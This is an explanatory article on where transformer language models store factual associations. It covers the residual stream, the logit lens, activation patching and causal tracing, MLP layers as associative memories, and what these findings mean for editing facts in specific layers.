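# Where language models store learned associations across their layers, and why later layers matter when models are edited

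## How a transformer passes information through its layers

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", a capable model puts most of its probability on "Seattle". The prompt never mentions Seattle, so the link between the tower and the city must come from the model's weights, which are numbers set during training and fixed afterward. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass a text through a stack of layers of the same design. Researchers have tried to find where in the stack such a link is stored and how the model retrieves it, partly because engineers could correct a fact stored in one place by changing the weights there instead of retraining the whole model. After such a correction, the model often answers a direct question about the fact correctly but fails on an indirect one, and the layers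 after the changed one contribute to both outcomes.

### From tokens to a prediction

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le". The model then converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes which token it is and its position in the text. This starting vector is the embedding, h(0). In GPT-2 XL, an older model with 48 layers, it has 1,600 entries.

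From there on, every layer makes additions. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, from which the Space Needle prompt comes, write the step from one layer to the next as

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the vector at one token position after layer l, a(l) is the output of the layer's attention part, and m(l) is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feed-forward network. The vector that is updated from layer to layer at a position is called the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is a hidden state. This account draws heavily on *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back to it. The last hidden state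 is therefore the sum of the embedding, every attention output and every MLP output at that position.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads running in parallel. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over that position and all earlier ones, uses them to average vectors derived from those positions' hidden states, and adds a transformed version of the average to the stream. The MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that typically makes it four times as long, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by another matrix that restores the original length. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), attributes the routing of information mainly to attention and much of the retrieval of facts to the MLP layers. These roles overlap, however. In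 *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) found attention heads whose own parameters map subjects to their attributes.

The readout follows the last layer. The model rescales the hidden state at the final position, here that of "downtown", and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary (50,257 in GPT-2). This gives every token a score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. "Seattle" gets the highest probability if the sum of everything the layers have added at that position aligns better with the row for "Seattle" than with any other row.

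### What can reach what

In a standard transformer, only attention moves information between positions, because the MLP layers, the rescaling and the additions act on each position separately. *Sightline* (2026) notes that some hybrid models replace part of their attention with state-space layers, which also move information along the text. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the role of attention with a model that has no layers. It embeds a token and immediately reads out a prediction, so it can only learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Such a model would have to guess the end of the Space Needle prompt from "downtown" alone, and adding MLP layers of any size without attention would not help.

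Information also passes only forward through the text, so each position has access to itself and earlier positions but not later ones. At "le", the end of the name, the computation can therefore use only "The Space Needle". It has no access to later words that would show whether the sentence is about the tower's city, height or architect. Anything the model retrieves at that position must be based on the name and any text before it.

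The layers also run in a fixed order, each taking its input from the layer below, so whatever layer l adds can affect only the layers after l and the readout. Within a layer, GPT-2's MLP also receives that layer's attention output, while GPT-J runs attention and the MLP in parallel. In the last layer, an addition at the final position, "downtown", can still affect the next word because the readout follows directly, but an addition at "le" cannot, because no attention remains to carry it to "downtown". Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) explain in *PatchLens* that each run of the model produces one token and has only the weights and the text to draw on. If layer 30 of 48 computes something that the weights of layer 10 could have used, it comes too late for that token.

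What a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it by adding roughly its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some MLP neurons and attention heads do this. Later layers may also build on an earlier addition or leave it alone, so the effect of an early-layer edit on the model's answer depends on what later layers do with the change.

### Stored in weights, carried in hidden states

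Researchers studying factual recall usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is in downtown, Seattle). They prompt the model with the subject and relation and test whether it produces the object. The model's weights may not store the fact as a triple. "Association" is a more general term for a learned link from an input pattern to an output.

An association stays in the weights whatever the prompt, while a hidden state depends on the prompt and exists only during one run. When the model processes the Space Needle prompt, some layer's weights turn the incoming vector into an addition that favours "Seattle", and the residual stream carries that addition to later layers. Here, "stored" describes information in the weights, and "carried" describes information in the hidden states.

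A hidden state can carry information that the weights do not store. In *interpreting GPT*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist (2020) gave GPT-2 a text in which the words "when people say plasma" occur twice, and cut it off just before the second "plasma". The model predicted the right word by copying it from earlier in the text, which required no stored fact about plasma. Similarly, "Seattle" might be in a hidden state because it appeared in an earlier sentence. Even if the prompt does not mention Seattle, finding it in the hidden state after layer 20 does not show which weights put it there, since any of the layers up to that point may have contributed. This is why Meng and colleagues ran separate experiments on hidden states and on weights.

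### Reading a hidden state through the vocabulary

A hidden state is a list of a thousand or more unlabeled numbers. nostalgebraist proposed the logit lens, which applies the model's own readout to hidden states from earlier layers. It rescales the hidden state after layer l and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to score each token. The highest-scoring tokens are what the model would predict if every layer after l added nothing.

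In GPT-2, the intermediate guesses are often wrong but plausible. After the "aut" of "autoregressive", the guess in the middle layers is "oreceptor", and it becomes "oregressive" only in later layers. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the Hugging Face site, applies the lens to Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The lower layers give "been", "not" and "a". After layer 26, "spider" and "legs" appear among the top tokens, and "eight" follows at layer 29.

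It is a little surprising that the logit lens works, because a model could rotate its vectors at every layer without losing information, and the lens would then produce gibberish. According to nostalgebraist, it works because each layer only adds to what is already there, so the coordinates tend to stay the same, and because a common training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. These are only tendencies, and Belrose and colleagues found the lens unreliable on BLOOM, OPT 125M and GPT-Neo. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes their remedy, a learned correction for each layer. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) instead uses the Jacobian lens, which replaces the layers that the logit lens skips with an estimate of their average effect on the output. In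 the Hugging Face explainer, the Jacobian lens shows "spiders" at layer 21 on the same spider prompt, several layers before the logit lens shows anything similar.

A blank readout is weak evidence that information is absent, because the information may lie along a direction that the unembedding matrix does not pick up. Researchers therefore also use probes, which are small classifiers trained to recover a chosen property from hidden states. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a probe on an early training checkpoint of Pythia-6.9B could distinguish singular from plural sentence subjects before the distinction appeared in the model's own readout.

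### Swapping a hidden state to see what changes

Neither a lens nor a probe shows that the model makes any use of what it finds. For that, someone has to interfere. Activation patching replaces part of one run with the corresponding part of another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, go through an example:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its internal vectors.
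2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but at one chosen place overwrite the vector with the saved one.
3. Compare the scores for "Paris" and "Rome" with those of the undisturbed run.
4. Repeat for other layers, positions or components.

If the answer moves toward "Paris", the substituted vector carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks and that the rest of the model used. Lincroft and colleagues applied both the lens and a patch to the same hidden state, taken after layer 20 at "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. The lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" only third. Patching the hidden state into "The Colosseum is in the city of" at the same layer changes the prediction from "Rome" to "Paris".

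The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Swapping in vectors from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would show where the model handles language, but might not affect its recall of the fact. The direction of the swap also matters. Putting intact vectors into a damaged run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer, while putting damaged vectors into an intact run tests whether the intact ones are necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Damaging either one breaks the answer, but restoring the neuron's output alone repairs it, because that output already includes the result of the head's computation. Restoring a vector in a later layer can therefore bring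 back "Seattle" even when earlier layers did all the retrieval. Causal tracing, the variant that Meng and colleagues used to look for facts, tests restoration.

Necessity tests can also miss a route that the model uses, because damaging it may change little if the model has a spare route to the same answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that the measure of success and the way of damaging the prompt can both change the conclusions.

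### Readable, needed, editable

"Where is the fact?" can mean three different things. It can mean where an observer can read the information with a lens or a probe. It can mean where the model's answer causally depends on that information, which researchers test by patching. It can also mean where a change to the weights will alter the answer.

Geva and colleagues projected GPT-J's hidden state at the last token of a subject's name onto the vocabulary and counted how many of the top 50 tokens also occurred in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly half, so the subject's attributes are easiest to read in the later layers. After layer 28, the last one, however, the hidden state at this position cannot affect the next word unless the prompt ends with the name. Editing the weights gives a different pattern. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase,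 Bansal and colleagues (2023) used a method that rewrites a single MLP layer so that it gives a new answer for a chosen subject. They tried nine of the 28 layers, from the first to the last, and the average success score was above 96% at all of them except layer 28. The architecture would lead one to expect that exception, since the method targets the last token of the name. The success at the other eight layers is harder to reconcile with the idea that each fact is stored in one place.

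Small models make it easier to distinguish the information a probe can read from the information the model needs. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could recover how deeply nested each position was, but deleting the directions the probes relied on barely affected performance. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its opening partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link cut it by 1.4. Further interventions suggested that the model does use the deleted directions to help steer attention.

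Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found the opposite mismatch in a 12-layer image transformer that counts objects. In its middle layers, probes recovered the total count poorly from image patches that contained objects, yet transplanting the hidden state of one such patch could flip the model's answer from 1 to 2. In the last layers, probes were over 90% accurate on the same kind of patch, but transplanting had no effect. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention has stopped collecting information from those positions by then.

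The layers where causal tracing finds the strongest effects are sometimes also the layers where edits work best. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares tracing effects with edit success across the layers of two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, because edits to Dream kept working in layers well past the point where the tracing effects had faded.

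## How an MLP layer can hold an association

To hold an association, weights must respond to the input pattern and then add something to the residual stream that favours the right output. An MLP layer has one matrix for each step. Together the two matrices contain about two-thirds of the weights in a typical transformer layer, and the rest are in attention.

### One lookup, step by step

In a middle layer of GPT-2 XL, the hidden state at "le", the last token of "Space Needle", is a vector x that reflects the name. The MLP's first matrix, W_in, and the nonlinear function f turn the rescaled x into a vector of 6,400 activations, k = f(W_in x). The second matrix, W_out, turns k into the MLP's output, m = W_out k.

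Each of the 6,400 entries in k is the activation of one neuron. The dot product of x and the neuron's row of W_in is large if the two point in similar directions, and f pushes negative results to roughly zero. The neuron then adds its column of W_out, scaled by its activation, to the stream. If the sum of these scaled columns points toward "Seattle", the layer has retrieved the city, and attention in later layers can carry it to the end of the prompt.

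Many recent models use a gated version called SwiGLU, in which an additional matrix gives each neuron a second number and the activation is the product of the two. The output is still a weighted sum of columns, as Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) explain in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*. Researchers agree on this arithmetic but differ on whether an association is stored in single neurons or in the matrix as a whole.

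### Neurons as memory slots

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva, Schuster and colleagues treated each neuron as a slot whose key is the neuron's row in W_in and whose value is its column in W_out. They tested this on a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen neurons, they collected the 25 training passages that activated it most and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. In layers 1–9 the patterns were mostly superficial, such as text ending in "substitutes", while in layers 10–16 they more often concerned meaning, such as passages about television shows.

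The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues projected each one onto the vocabulary and checked whether its top token matched the word that followed the passage that most activated the neuron. The two almost never matched in layers 1–10. In the upper layers the match rate rose to 3.5%, still low but far above the chance rate of 0.0004%. A typical input also activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every neuron in it. So even if each neuron is a slot, the layer's output usually combines many slots.

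In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for the slots that hold particular facts. They used BERT-base, a 12-layer model that fills in blanks, with prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___." For each neuron, they raised the activation gradually from zero to its actual value and added up the effect on the probability of the right answer. Keeping only the neurons that scored highly across several wordings of the same fact left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact, mostly in the top layers. Setting these neurons' activations to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%.

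These results are weaker than the name "knowledge neurons" suggests. Dai and colleagues adjusted their threshold to select an average of two to five neurons, so the small number is partly a product of the method. Silencing the neurons also left most of the answer's probability intact. They measured neurons only at the blank, where the model produces its answer, so the concentration in the top layers does not show at what depth the model processes the subject.

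In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) raised another objection by applying the same search to grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". They concluded that MLP weights store patterns of word use, which they do not count as knowledge. This is a good argument against a special store for facts, but a weaker one against the idea that MLP layers hold associations, since a link between a noun's number and "these" is also an association.

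More recent work has found single neurons easier to interpret. On standard benchmarks, Ye and colleagues found them about as interpretable as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break a layer's activity into interpretable parts. However, some of those benchmarks are easy. In one test on Gemma 2 2B, classifiers using neuron activations averaged 83% accuracy, and they still averaged 80% when the model had random, untrained weights.

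### The whole matrix as one memory

Meng and colleagues instead treated W_out as a linear associative memory, an idea from the 1970s. The key is the layer's whole activation vector k at the last subject token, and the value is its whole output m. The layer doesn't need a neuron dedicated to the Space Needle, as long as the name produces a distinctive combination of activations.

A small example shows how one matrix can hold several pairs. Suppose keys have only two entries, and let s and p be perpendicular vectors of length 1 that favour "Seattle" and "Paris". The Space Needle has the key k₁ = (1, 0) and the Eiffel Tower has k₂ = (0, 1). A simple way to store both pairs is to multiply each value by its key, which gives a matrix, and add up the results:

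W = s k₁ᵀ + p k₂ᵀ

When the layer multiplies W by some key k, it gets s(k₁·k) + p(k₂·k), so each stored value is scaled by the overlap between its key and k. The two keys here are at right angles and have no overlap, so the Space Needle's key returns exactly s and the Eiffel Tower's returns exactly p.

Suppose the Eiffel Tower's key is instead (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with the Space Needle's by 0.6. The Space Needle's key then returns s + 0.6p, so the answer is still "Seattle", but by a smaller margin. If we also add the Louvre, which is in Paris too, with the key (0.6, −0.8), the Space Needle's key returns s + 1.2p and the answer becomes "Paris". Neither Paris fact interferes enough to displace "Seattle" on its own, but the two together do.

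A better choice of W can remove some of the interference. If the keys are the columns of a matrix K and the values are the columns of V, the least-squares solution W = V K⁺ brings W K as close as possible to V, where K⁺ is the pseudoinverse of K. When only the Space Needle and the Eiffel Tower are stored, this W returns s and p exactly, even though the keys overlap. When the Louvre is added, no matrix can get all three right. The two Paris keys add up to 1.2 times the Space Needle's key, so any W that scores "Paris" above "Seattle" for both of them must do the same for the Space Needle.

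Keys in GPT-2 XL have 6,400 entries, so W_out can return exact values for up to 6,400 keys if none of them is a linear combination of the others. With more keys, it can generally only approximate the values, which is why Meng and colleagues write W K ≈ V. Changing W_out for one key to edit a fact also affects every key that overlaps with it. Their editing method, the rank-one update, is therefore designed to disturb other keys as little as possible.

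If only a few neurons were active for each input, the two readings would nearly coincide, since the key would amount to a short list of slots. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B comes fairly close to this. Removing the weakest 92.2% of its neuron activations on each run raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one main function, and some had several. But the remaining 7.8% of activations still cover many neurons, and the experiment measured general prediction, not the recall of individual facts.

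### Building a memory without training

In the example with the Louvre, W_out fails because the keys overlap too much. A real layer can reduce this problem before W_out is involved, because W_in and the nonlinearity can turn similar hidden states into less similar keys. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, used this to write facts directly into a gated MLP without any training. Given an input vector xᵢ and a value vᵢ for each fact, their recipe is short:

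1. Fill two matrices, A and G, with random numbers.
2. For each fact, compute the key φ(xᵢ) by multiplying A xᵢ and G xᵢ entry by entry.
3. Set the output matrix B to the sum of all the products vᵢ φ(xᵢ)ᵀ.

The third step is Hebbian learning, the storage rule used in the example. The first two steps reduce the overlaps. With enough neurons, the overlap between two keys is close to the square of the overlap between the original inputs, apart from a common scale factor. If the three landmark vectors are the inputs, the other two landmarks' overlaps with the Space Needle shrink from 0.6 to 0.36. The layer then returns s + 0.72p for the Space Needle, so "Seattle" is again the top answer.

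Garcia and colleagues count a fact as stored if the output scores higher with the right value than with any other. The difference between the right value's score and a competitor's is the margin, which they split into a signal from the fact itself and cross-talk from all the others. In the example the signal is 1 and the cross-talk is −0.72, so the margin is 0.28. For F facts whose inputs and values spread evenly in all directions, they proved that the smallest margin is at least

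1 − C √(F log F / (m d))

where m is here the number of neurons, d is the length of the input vectors and C is a constant. The number of weights is proportional to m × d, so the layer can store F facts with a number of weights proportional to F log F. No design can improve on this rate if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, because picking one of F answers takes log F bits and the layer has to do so for F facts. The proof counts weights, however, and the construction needs another logarithmic factor if one counts bits. Inputs or values that cluster together also raise the cost.

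Even the best version of the construction, which fits A and G to the data instead of choosing them at random, needed about 6 to 10 times as many weights as a trained MLP that stored the same number of facts.

Garcia and colleagues also put these layers into a one-layer transformer, which had to find a key token among meaningless ones and give the matching value. Attention also picked up some of the meaningless tokens, so the MLP received an inexact version of the input, and a margin just above zero was too small for reliable answers. *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier construction by the same group that had already made it possible to change what a transformer recalls by replacing the whole MLP.

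The construction proves that an MLP of the kind used in current models can store facts at the best possible rate, and that attention can use them. It does not show that trained models store facts this way. A companion article, *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026), cites measurements in which real language models store facts at close to the same rate, but other mechanisms could reach that rate too. Garcia and colleagues also proved that any MLP can be rewritten as a Hebbian memory of any sufficiently varied set of example inputs, including random ones, so this result cannot be used to tell which facts a trained layer has stored.

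In a rival account, the MLP stores no facts. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with up to 16 relations per subject. Each subject's embedding came to contain all its attributes, superimposed, and the MLP learned to pick out the one that matched the relation in the prompt. To test this, they froze the trained model, invented new facts and calculated new subject embeddings to encode them. The MLP answered a substantial share of the new questions without retraining, which it could not have done if it had only stored a table of the old facts. When they kept the embeddings random throughout training, the other weights had to store the facts, and the model needed much longer vectors to learn them all.

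In pretrained models, the evidence for this account is only correlational. Ravfogel and colleagues used a linear probe to read attributes from the hidden state at the last subject token, and the probe worked best at roughly 50–80% of the model's depth. But the attributes would also be readable there if earlier MLP layers had retrieved them and added them to the residual stream.

### Stored facts that the model fails to recall

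An associative memory returns the right value only if it receives a key close to the stored one. The key it receives depends on the hidden state, which depends on the preceding text and on every earlier layer. A model can therefore store a fact and still give a wrong answer when the text produces a key too far from the stored one.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often models store a fact but fail to recall it, using 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the original passage up to that point. It counted the fact as known only if the model could also answer four questions without the passage, including two that asked for the subject instead of the object. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25–33% when they had to answer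 immediately. Across the models, reasoning in text before answering recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that a model could not recall directly.

These definitions rely only on behaviour, and a passage of about 100 words might help a model infer a fact it never stored, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts. The standard for knowing a fact is also strict, since a model must pass all four questions to meet it. However, work on models' internal states supports the same conclusion. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes cases in which the right answer can be identified perfectly from a model's internal states, yet the model is unlikely to produce it even once in many attempts.

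If a bad key causes some of these failures, a better key should fix them. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) took the better key from another model. The key here is the hidden state at the last subject token, from which later layers retrieve the answer. They first tested whether such states can move between models by patching activations from a donor model into a recipient. For example, they take the donor's state for "France" and convert it to the recipient's coordinates, using a rotation and a single scale factor fitted on fewer than 5,000 facts that both models recall. They then replace the recipient's own state at "Germany" in "The capital of Germany is" with the converted state. The transfer succeeds if the recipient answers "Paris".

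Cheng and colleagues tested 20 pairs drawn from 12 models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, using 8,800 facts covering 16 relations. The median success rate was 41%. Using the recipient's own state for "France" gave 55%, while controls such as random rotations never exceeded 2.2%. Converted states from a donor also recovered 18% of the facts that the recipient had stored but failed to recall.

This suggests that at least some failures come from how the model represents the subject, not from missing information in its weights. The conclusion depends on the donor's state acting only as a key. If the donor had already begun its own lookup, its hidden state could contain part of the answer. The other 82% are also hard to interpret, because swapping in a model's own state works only about half the time even for facts it can recall. A failed swap is therefore weak evidence that a fact is missing.

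### A lookup table added by design

Recognising a name can take several layers. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example in which a model processes "Diana, Princess of Wales". In layers 1 and 2, the hidden state at the last token represents only the country, Wales. It represents a royal title by layer 4 and Diana herself only at layer 6.

Engram, a system developed at DeepSeek and Peking University, gives the model a large table to save it some of this work. The last two or three tokens determine which entries the model retrieves, so it does not have to build a key first. A gate then compares the retrieved vector with the current hidden state and reduces the vector's contribution if the two do not match. The result goes into the residual stream.

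The table can go in at any layer, so the group measured where it helps most. They added a table with 1.6 billion parameters to a 12-layer model with 3 billion parameters and tried each layer in turn. Layer 2 worked best, lowering the prediction loss from 1.808 to 1.770, and the benefit shrank as they moved the table deeper. Layer 1 was worse than layer 2. They attribute this to the gate, because attention has not yet given the hidden state any context at that point. Splitting the same number of parameters between layers 2 and 6 lowered the loss slightly further, to 1.768.

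In a larger version with 30 layers and 27 billion parameters, the hidden states at layer 5 were most similar to those at about layer 12 of a same-sized model without the table. This fits the idea that the table reduces the processing early layers need to assemble names and set phrases. It does not mean that ordinary transformers store their facts in layer 2, because the table responds only to short strings of tokens and the loss covers all kinds of text.

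The table seems to hold much of the larger model's knowledge. With the table switched off, the model kept only 29–44% of its original scores on factual benchmarks, compared with 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text. Some of the drop may come from the switch-off itself, because the model never ran without the table during training.

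## Where in the prompt and at what depth a fact is looked up

Engram's designers chose which layers would hold its table, but nobody chooses where an ordinary transformer looks up a fact, so researchers have to find out by experiment. In the Space Needle prompt, the lookup could happen at "le", where the name is complete, or at "downtown", after the model has also processed the words that specify which fact is needed. Most experiments suggest that it happens at the end of the name, in early or middle layers, and that attention later carries the result to the final position. Results are less consistent on how concentrated the lookup is and how much of it attention performs.

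### Damaging the name and repairing one state

Causal tracing, the form of activation patching that Meng and colleagues used, runs the same prompt three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally, and the experimenter saves every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The model can no longer tell which landmark the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
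3. The restored run repeats the corrupted run, except that the experimenter overwrites the hidden state at one position and layer with the saved clean one. The later layers then run without further interference.

Let P(o) be the probability of the right answer o in the clean run, P\*(o) its probability in the corrupted run, and P\*ₕ(o) its probability after restoring a hidden state h. Then

total effect = P(o) − P\*(o)

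indirect effect of h = P\*ₕ(o) − P\*(o)

The terms come from mediation analysis in statistics, where an indirect effect is the part of a cause's influence that passes through an intermediate variable. Suppose the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 60% to 10%, and restoring one hidden state raises it to 35%. The total effect is 50 points and the indirect effect is 25, so restoring this one state recovers half of the lost probability.

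Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL could complete correctly. For each prompt they drew ten samples of noise, with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings. The noise reduced the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, a reported average total effect of 18.6 points.

### An early site and a late site

Repeating the third run for every position and layer produces a map of indirect effects. In GPT-2 XL, the strong effects fall into two regions. One is at the final position in the last layers, which is expected because the readout comes directly after them.

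The other region is at the last subject token in the middle layers. The average effect there peaks at 8.7 points at layer 15 (the sixteenth of 48, since tracing studies usually number layers from 0). A single vector therefore recovers almost half of the total effect. The architecture doesn't require this early site, since information about the name could have stayed spread over its tokens until attention collected it at "downtown".

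Individual facts differ from the average. For each prompt, Meng and colleagues picked the most effective state at the last subject token. Restoring it raised the right answer's probability to 19.5% on average, 11 percentage points above the corrupted run. In some prompts, the decisive token came earlier in the name. Restoring "Windows" mattered more than restoring "Player" when the prompt asked for the maker of Windows Media Player, and "Mitsubishi" mattered more than "Electric" for the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, which makes sense because the first word already identifies the company. In a few prompts, no token of the name was decisive.

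To separate the two parts of a layer, they restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs. Restoring a single layer's output usually had a negligible effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last subject token, the effect of the MLP outputs peaked at 6.6 points, for the ten layers around layer 17, compared with 1.6 points for attention. At the final position, attention mattered more, with its largest effect around layer 32. These figures are not directly comparable with the 8.7 points, because a restored hidden state includes everything that earlier layers have added at that position, while a restored window includes only what its ten layers add.

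### Freezing the MLPs

The clean state at layer 15 might already contain "Seattle", or it might only identify the Space Needle, leaving later layers to look up the city. To distinguish these cases, Meng and colleagues restored a state as before but fixed the MLP outputs at the same position to their values from the corrupted run. Freezing these outputs should remove the restored state's effect if later MLP layers still have to do the lookup, and should matter little if the lookup is already complete.

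States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. The MLP layers in between must therefore contribute something that the lowest states lack. Freezing the attention outputs instead did not produce this difference between lower and higher layers.

This result is stronger evidence for a lookup in the MLP layers than the 6.6 points, because it shows that the clean name helps little without them. However, the MLPs computed the frozen outputs from an unrecognisable name, so these outputs may push the model toward wrong answers. The lower the layer at which a state is restored, the more of these outputs are added to it. The attention test partly controls for this, since the frozen attention outputs also come from the damaged name and did not have the same effect.

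From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that each middle MLP layer takes in a representation of the subject and adds properties the model has memorised about it. The additions accumulate, and attention in higher layers copies the result to the final position. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well.

### From the name to the answer

Causal tracing shows which states are sufficient to restore an answer, but not how information moves between positions. Geva and colleagues traced this movement in their 2023 study of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using attention knockout. Before an attention head averages over positions, it gives each one a score and converts the scores into weights with a softmax. Setting a score to minus infinity makes its weight exactly zero, so the head cannot read from that position. Because the input stays intact, knockout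 tests whether the blocked connection is necessary for the answer.

Geva and colleagues blocked the final position from reading either the subject or the other words. They did this in all attention heads across nine neighbouring layers of GPT-2 XL, or five of GPT-J, at every depth. They tested each model on about 1,200 prompts that it answered correctly. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60% of its original value. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35–45%, with the largest drops in earlier layers. The other words mattered at earlier layers than the subject did, whether the subject came before or after the words that express the relation.

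"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" concluded that recall has three steps. Early layers add many of the subject's attributes to the representation of its last token. Information about the relation then reaches the final position in the prompt. Finally, attention in the upper layers uses the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject's representation.

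One experiment tested the enrichment step in GPT-2 XL by setting the MLP or attention outputs of ten consecutive layers to zero at the last subject token, then reading the hidden state at layer 40. Normally, the top tokens for "Iron Man" at that layer include "Marvel", "Avenger", "Stark" and "armor". Removing the early MLP outputs cut the share of top tokens related to the subject by about 88% on average, while removing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%. The subject's token embeddings alone scored much lower than the enriched state, so the layers add most of the attributes.

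In the extraction step, the model selects one attribute of the subject. For prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", Geva and colleagues projected each attention layer's output at the final position onto the vocabulary and checked whether the top token was the model's eventual answer, "Apple" in this case. In GPT-2 XL, it was in at least one layer for 68.2% of the prompts. The share fell to 30.2% when they blocked attention to the subject, and was 31.3% for MLP outputs. At the layers where attention promoted the answer to first place, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own hidden state, so the attention heads do more than copy the subject's most prominent attribute.

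Extraction also depends on enrichment. Giving the later attention layers an early version of the subject's hidden state lowered the extraction rate by up to half. Doing the same with the other words had a weaker effect, which suggests that their representations are ready much earlier.

In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% of those in GPT-J, an attention head's own weights linked one of the subject's tokens to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, these links spanned 150 heads, mostly in layers 24–45.

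The projections are approximate, especially in early layers. Attention knockout is also imperfect, because information can still travel through other words. For example, attention in an early layer could carry information from "le" to "is", and a later layer could carry it from "is" to "downtown", even though the direct connection is blocked. Blocking several layers at once reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. The large drops in probability still show that the direct connections matter, but the 40% or more that remains may depend on indirect connections or on layers outside the blocked window.

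### Partial answers that add up

The three-step account suggests a fairly precise query, in which the final position asks the subject for its city and gets "Seattle". Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found a looser process, mainly in the 32-layer model Pythia-2.8b. They used direct logit attribution, which applies the model's readout to the output of each attention head and MLP layer separately to measure its contribution to every token's score. They also divided each head's contribution according to the words it read from, and found four sources that favour the right answer:

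- Subject heads read mostly from the name and extract a particular kind of attribute, whether or not the prompt asks for it. In "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still promotes "basketball".
- Relation heads read mostly from the words that express the relation. Given "has the capital city", they promote many capitals, and largely the same ones for every country.
- Mixed heads do both.
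- MLP layers also promote many answers of the type that the relation calls for.

They classed a head as a subject head if the subject's words contributed more than ten times as much as the relation's words to its score for the right answer, and as a relation head if the reverse was true.

With invented scores for the Space Needle prompt, the sum might look like this:

| Source of the contribution | Seattle | tower | London |
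|---|---|---|---|
| Heads reading the name | 3 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Heads and MLP layers responding to "is in downtown" | 2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Sum | 5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The name alone would produce "tower", and the relation alone would produce "London". The model predicts "Seattle" because it is the only candidate that both support. This would also explain why Pythia's next most likely predictions include wrong attributes of the right subject and answers of the right type that belong to other subjects.

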